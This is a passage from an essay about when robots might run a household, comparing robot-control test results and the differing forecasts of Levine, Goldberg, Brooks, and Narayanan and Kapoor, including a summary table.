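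One reader of the magazine's essay thought it had overlooked a simpler approach, in which a superhuman AI does the work by steering a robot directly, without first inventing a new robot algorithm. People can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, and the reader expected such an AI to do at least as well.

There is good evidence for part of this. In Chen and colleagues' tests, people steering the robots completed every real task, while even the best policy failed at most of them. The robots were good enough for those tasks, so the policies failed for lack of skill. HomeBody and HITCH are early attempts to let a general model steer. Qwen3.8-Max's result of 12.2% suggests that general ability doesn't yet transfer well to operating a body, though Lu and colleagues did not test the strongest models.

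### When will robots run a household?

Forecasters who seem to disagree about household robots are often predicting different things. Levine described to Patel a robot that has dinner ready at six, does the laundry on Saturdays, checks once a week what to buy, and keeps this up for six months or a year. Patel asked when a machine would run his house as well as a human housekeeper. Pressed for a number, Levine gave a median estimate of 2030. He also hoped that a robot would be doing some useful job for real customers within one or two years.

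Goldberg is far more cautious in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). He said humanoid surgeons and butlers would not arrive in two years, five years "or even 10 years".

| Forecaster | What has to happen | When | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine, September 2025 | A robot runs a house by itself | 2030 (median) | Combining known learning methods |
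| Goldberg, September 2025 | Humanoids work as surgeons or butlers | Not within ten years | Dexterity and lack of data |
| Brooks, 2025 | Humanoids do people's manual jobs equally well and for less money | Not for decades | Hands and touch |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | AI transforms the economy | Over decades | Adoption |

Levine and Goldberg disagree mostly about how fast robots can learn. If a robot is running a house as well as a housekeeper in 2030, Goldberg's prediction about robot butlers will have been wrong.

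Brooks sets a different test, which includes price and covers every manual job, so a $200,000 machine on wheels could fulfil Levine's forecast without contradicting Brooks. Brooks expects plenty of humanoid robots in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's humanoids. Still, a housekeeper's work takes skilled hands, so a robot that did all of it would weaken his argument about touch.

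These forecasts all date from 2025, before Figure's trials in 30 homes, AgiBot's experiment with 96 robots and Holson's change of mind about simple grippers. Levine's shorter forecast is harder to judge. His company's robot at the chocolate factory did a useful job for a real customer, but he still regarded it as an experiment.

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They argue that AI can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design, though they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. Part of their evidence is that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after OpenAI added them, even though using them required no hardware.
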